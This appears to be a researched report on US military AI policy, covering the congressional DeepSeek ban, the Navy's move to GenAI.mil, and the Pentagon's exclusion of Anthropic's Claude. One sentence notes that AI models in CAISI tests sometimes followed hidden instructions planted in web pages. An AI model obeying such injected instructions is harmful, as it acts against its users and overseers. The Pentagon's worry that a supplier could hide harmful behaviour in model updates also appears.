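Congress dealt with DeepSeek in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The act was enacted on 18 December 2025. The section's text is in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

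The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to "require the exclusion and removal of covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices, including those of the Navy and Marine Corps. The duty falls on the secretary, so a sailor would normally learn of the requirement through an order.

The ban applies to any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. It also applies to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least a 20 percent stake. Congress did not distinguish between an app and model weights, so the ban also covers a copy of R1 on an isolated server.

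**Successor models.** The ban extends to "successor artificial intelligence", so DeepSeek cannot avoid it by releasing a model under a new name. Congress did not define the term. V4 is clearly covered, because DeepSeek developed it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that an American company makes by retraining DeepSeek's weights. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a commentary on the act by the law firm Freshfields, warned of "potentially complex questions" about what the term covers.

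A contractor may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. A shipbuilder's engineers couldn't use DeepSeek to write code for a Navy order, but the wording doesn't seem to stop the company from using it on an unrelated civilian job. Ask Sage would have had to withdraw DeepSeek from its Pentagon service or rely on a waiver.

The secretary may grant waivers case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities, and for "mission critical functions". He must then take the steps he considers necessary to reduce the risks. The grounds for a waiver are broad, and Section 1532 does not require the secretary to publish one.

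Within the same 30 days, the secretary had to "consider" guidance excluding AI from other companies that he decides pose a risk to national security, but he did not have to issue it. These companies can include any AI provider based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and any on certain US government lists. If he issues the guidance, the ban on contractors expands to match.

Section 1532 automatically excludes only DeepSeek, High Flyer and firms tied to High Flyer, but some summaries don't make this clear. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting AI from those four countries, and Freshfields merges the two groups of companies into a single definition of "covered AI". Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies,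 as Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) confirms. The secretary could therefore exclude its models, but Section 1532 does not do so automatically.

A separate provision, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* (AGORA), gives the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to develop standards for keeping DeepSeek off intelligence agencies' systems.

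### How the Pentagon and the Navy carried it out

No public order from the Pentagon or the Navy carrying out Section 1532 has turned up, nor has any guidance on other Chinese AI companies. The Pentagon may well have sent the instruction internally instead, to the people who manage its networks.

Public traces of Section 1532 might appear in the Pentagon's contract rules, which also bind Navy contracting officers. On 29 June 2026 the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War added a new part to them called "Prohibited Sources". The covering memo lists the laws it puts into effect. They include two that restrict dealings with Chinese military companies and their lobbyists, but not Section 1532. A revised version in July doesn't list it either.

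Contractors are still bound, because Congress addressed the ban to them directly. But a small supplier might not know about the ban without a standard clause in its contract. Freshfields expected that companies would have to certify their compliance before winning a contract, and could face fraud claims if the certification was false.

### The Homeland Security order

Civilian agencies got their own ban on 24 July 2026, in an order from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. The order became public only in October, through a notice in the Federal Register. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording addresses American products built on DeepSeek's weights much more clearly than Section 1532 does. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek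 from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that such products are hard to track, and that the order does not apply to private computers or personal use.

The order does not bind the Navy, because the Navy isn't a civilian agency. It also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. If counted from July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public heard of the order. However, Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days.

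Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning immediately accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and politicising technology and trade, as reported in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The objection has some force against a ban on weights that run on American servers, where the published evidence of risk is thinnest, but much less against a ban on the app. Few governments would want their officials' prompts stored where a rival's intelligence services could demand them.

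### One sailor, three ways of using DeepSeek

If a sailor was among the few people who received the January 2025 email, the rules depend on where the sailor uses DeepSeek.

| Use | Email of January 2025 | Rathbun's 2023 memo | Section 1532 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App on a private phone, to plan a holiday | Prohibited | No apparent bearing | Not covered |
| Website on a work computer, to draft a report | Prohibited | Not recommended if the use is "operational"; limits on what to enter | Pentagon must exclude it |
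| Weights inside an approved platform | Prohibited, if read literally | Probably acceptable | Pentagon must exclude it, unless the secretary grants a waiver |

The Navy's email is the only rule against using DeepSeek on a sailor's private phone, because Section 1532 covers only the department's own systems and devices. But if the sailor pastes part of a maintenance report into DeepSeek, the rules on releasing government information apply no matter who owns the phone.

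The work computer is the easiest case because the email and the statute both exclude DeepSeek there. The sailor might also have found the site blocked from 28 January 2025 onward.

Section 1532 changed the rules most for approved platforms. Its test is who developed the model, so a platform's security approval makes no difference. Rathbun's concerns were different, and a platform that kept prompts on authorised servers would seem to meet them even if it ran a Chinese model.

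## Which tools may sailors and Marines use now?

The Department of the Navy now wants sailors and Marines to do their everyday AI work on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In January 2026 the department ordered every command to move to the site. In 2023 Rathbun had advised against operational use of Google's and OpenAI's public chatbots.

### The Navy's own chatbot

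Before that, the Navy tried to build its own chatbot. DoN GPT ran in Flank Speed, the department's Microsoft 365 service, which holds sensitive unclassified information at IL5. The chatbot's makers hoped to reach every Navy and Marine Corps user through Flank Speed, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the Navy’s strategic pursuit to prototype and deploy genAI at scale*. Jacob Glassman, a technical adviser to the Navy's acquisition chief, said in June 2025 that a first group of staff had tried DoN GPT for 45 days.

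Glassman's team had tuned the tool on about 12 years of the Navy's acquisition strategies, the documents that explain how it plans to buy something. In a demonstration, Glassman asked for a strategy to buy sharks with laser beams attached to their heads, and had one in five minutes, misspellings included. The request was a joke, so it doesn't show whether a real strategy would pass review. He thought one person with DoN GPT might do in a week what had taken three or four full-time staff. That appealed to the Navy, which had just lost about 10 percent of its civilian workforce.

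Searches found no account of the planned beta trials or of any decision to close DoN GPT. The Navy has probably retired it or merged it with something else, since the department told commands in January 2026 to consolidate tools of this kind.

### What GenAI.mil offers

The War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. More than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors may use it. Lawfare reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them in a memo to "log in, learn" the platform and work it into their daily routines immediately.

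Users can chat with the model, ask questions about files they upload, and use a "deep research" mode. The model can also search the web before it answers. The Pentagon said in its announcement that these searches "ensure outputs are reliable", which is too strong. The U.S. Marine Corps tells its users that answers may be inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and holds them accountable for anything they produce with the site.

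Gemini is a commercial model of the kind Rathbun warned about, but on GenAI.mil it runs in an environment that the Pentagon has certified for CUI at IL5. A sailor can therefore upload a pump's maintenance manual there, even if the manual is CUI, but not to the public version of Gemini. Users may not enter classified information on GenAI.mil. They also may not enter health records or personally identifiable information, even when these are CUI. In 2024 the Marine Corps suggested using CamoGPT for award citations. A Marine who wants the same help on GenAI.mil should presumably leave out the recipient's name.

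The Pentagon and the Marine Corps did not say in their announcements how much of a prompt leaves the secure environment when the model searches the web. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions of the kind CAISI tested, which American models sometimes followed.

### The order of 28 January 2026

No public copy of the department's memo has turned up. The fullest account is Edwards (2026), *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*. The assistant secretary for research, development and acquisition, the principal military deputy and the department CIO issued the memo together, making GenAI.mil the "mandated" generative AI platform and setting a timetable.

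| Deadline | What had to happen | Public evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February 2026 (15 days) | Commands report every current and planned generative AI tool, classified or not, to a task force under the CIO, who sends a combined report to the Secretary of the Navy | No report found |
| 14 March (45 days) | Owners of existing tools receive notice to start consolidating | No notices found |
| 30 April | All organisations and commands move to GenAI.mil | No compliance figures found |
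| Every six months | The department updates the memo to cover new features | No update found; the first was due around the end of July |

(The first two dates assume that the department counted from 28 January.)

The order cannot cover all AI work. Commands had to report their classified tools but could not move classified work to an IL5 site. In May, a Pentagon official said the department was still working to bring GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

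The consolidation is part of Operation Cattle Drive, a Navy effort that began in 2020 to retire duplicate IT systems. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, told a conference days before the April deadline that GenAI.mil had the Navy's "Horizon 1" rating, which is for fully deployed services. He said the Navy had recorded hundreds of uses for it. MeriTalk, which covered the conference, reported that he also saw shutting down old systems as a persistent challenge, because the Navy has thousands of applications and more than 100 data environments.

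Fanelli was talking about Navy IT in general, so his comments are only weak evidence that commands missed the deadline. It is also unclear what commands had to do to meet it. A command could have moved its staff to GenAI.mil by 30 April but left an old chatbot running for months.

People in the department could still build specialised tools. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy* describes how Lt. Jonathan Shepherd used free tools available to government staff to build a program that ranks a ship's maintenance jobs by urgency. It took him less than six weeks. According to the same article, a second department memo in early spring 2026 from Fanelli and the chief data and AI officer, Stuart Wagner, promoted free AI training and asked staff to measure the time they saved. The CIO's team also planned a contest for the largest measurable savings.

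Staff at the Naval Air Warfare Center, the source of the advisory behind the DeepSeek email, use AI for purchasing. Shaele Baker, a resource specialist in its Weapons Division, said AI let a small team there handle purchases as if it were 30 percent larger. The figure is Baker's own estimate, and entrants in a contest for time savings have no reason to estimate low.

### The Marine Corps' version

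The Marine Corps issued its own order, MARADMIN 018/26, a week before the department's memo. The order made GenAI.mil the Corps' standard platform, authorised Marines, civilians and contractors to use it on government equipment, and announced that NIPRGPT was closing. Any command that wants to develop, buy or field a separate generative AI tool must now first get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, a three-star general at headquarters. Under the December 2024 rules, commands registered tools and assessed the risks themselves.

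The Marine Corps set no deadline for the move, which it aimed at "duplicative, general-purpose" use. It explicitly allowed Marines to keep using CamoGPT and other systems that meet government requirements, for their approved purposes.

This is hard to reconcile with the department's memo, which also applies to the Marine Corps and, as Edwards describes it, required every organisation to move by 30 April. The Marine message lets Marines use CamoGPT to summarise an unclassified report, but the department's later order seems to direct them to GenAI.mil. CamoGPT's version for the Secret network is an easier case, because GenAI.mil had no equivalent when the department wrote its memo. The department most likely wanted to end duplicate chatbots for unclassified work and leave specialised and classified tools alone, but nobody has published the text that would settle the question.

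### How ChatGPT and Grok joined

ChatGPT became available to users almost seven months after the Pentagon announced it. The Pentagon said on 9 February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). By June, OpenAI expected it to debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The product, ChatGPT Mil, opened on 31 August "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

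The Pentagon has published little about those tests, but court papers about another model, Anthropic's Claude, give some idea of the process. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude before it goes into operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. OpenAI's model presumably went through similar ones.

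ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administrative work that involves many documents. Users can set up a custom version for a repeated task such as filling in travel forms. Like Gemini on the same site, it can handle controlled unclassified information, so a sailor can now use it to rewrite an internal memo that was never cleared for release. Nothing published suggests that the Navy has relaxed its limits on what people may type into the public ChatGPT.

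Sources disagree about when Grok was added to GenAI.mil. CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026) listed it in March as one of the site's original tools, and Edwards also wrote that the Pentagon had already added it. But Vincent (2026), citing Pentagon officials, reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT both became available on 31 August.

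The August date is much more likely. CDO Magazine also wrote that the Pentagon had integrated ChatGPT in March, which was wrong by more than five months, so it probably mistook announcements for launches. In May a Pentagon official still expected additional models "within the next few months". A small group may have tested Grok earlier, but ordinary sailors and Marines could use it from 31 August 2026.

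### How many people use it

GenAI.mil had more than a million users by February 2026. By July it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. That is a little over half of the people eligible to use it. The latest figure is about half a million "power users", which Harper (2026) reported in September in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. This is about one in six of those eligible, and is probably a better guide to regular use, since the larger totals may include people who logged in only once after Hegseth's memo.

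All these figures are for the whole Pentagon. No separate count for the Navy or Marine Corps has turned up.

In July 2026 the acting Secretary of the Navy, Hung Cao, signed a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence". It took effect immediately, but the department did not approve any new chatbot when it announced the strategy. The Department of the Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) lists six aims, including faster trials of promising AI projects, better data and infrastructure, and more training.

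The aim most relevant to users is to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". In January the department had done nearly the opposite when it chose a platform. The two policies are compatible if headquarters chooses the general chatbot and local commanders decide which tasks are safe to give it. This arrangement would not allow anyone to approve DeepSeek, which Congress excluded in Section 1532.

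### Why Claude is missing

The Pentagon also excludes AI models for reasons other than foreign origin. It has excluded Claude, which is made by an American company, Anthropic, and had already passed the security checks relevant to GenAI.mil. The government authorised Claude for IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

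The dispute began with talks about GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join the site only if the company allowed "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

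President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. He used two laws, one for national security systems and one for government purchasing more broadly. Days later the Pentagon's CIO ordered the department's components, including the Navy, to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

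The Pentagon argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that a hostile supplier might alter or disable a model during military operations. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

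Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It said the two limits were only contract terms, and that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. The government did not rebut this evidence and shifted to arguing that Anthropic might hide harmful behaviour in future updates. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

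The worry about updates is reasonable in principle, like Homeland Security's warning about DeepSeek's weights. But Google or OpenAI could hide something too, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the technical argument alone can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The explanation depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust the company, and judges have disagreed about that.

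On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, and that Anthropic did not meet the national security systems law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the purchasing law. By two votes to one, it held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, but that would be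 an odd reason to dissent, so the summary has probably lost a "not".)

The September decision did not overturn the August one, because the two concern different laws, but it left the Pentagon with a legal basis for excluding Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

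For most sailors and Marines, the practical effect was that Claude never appeared on GenAI.mil. Some Navy offices may have lost access to it on other systems, but no public account shows which offices used it or whether they removed it on time. Even if Anthropic won in court, sailors would not necessarily get Claude. Even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, and Anthropic would still have to settle its dispute with the Pentagon over "any lawful use".
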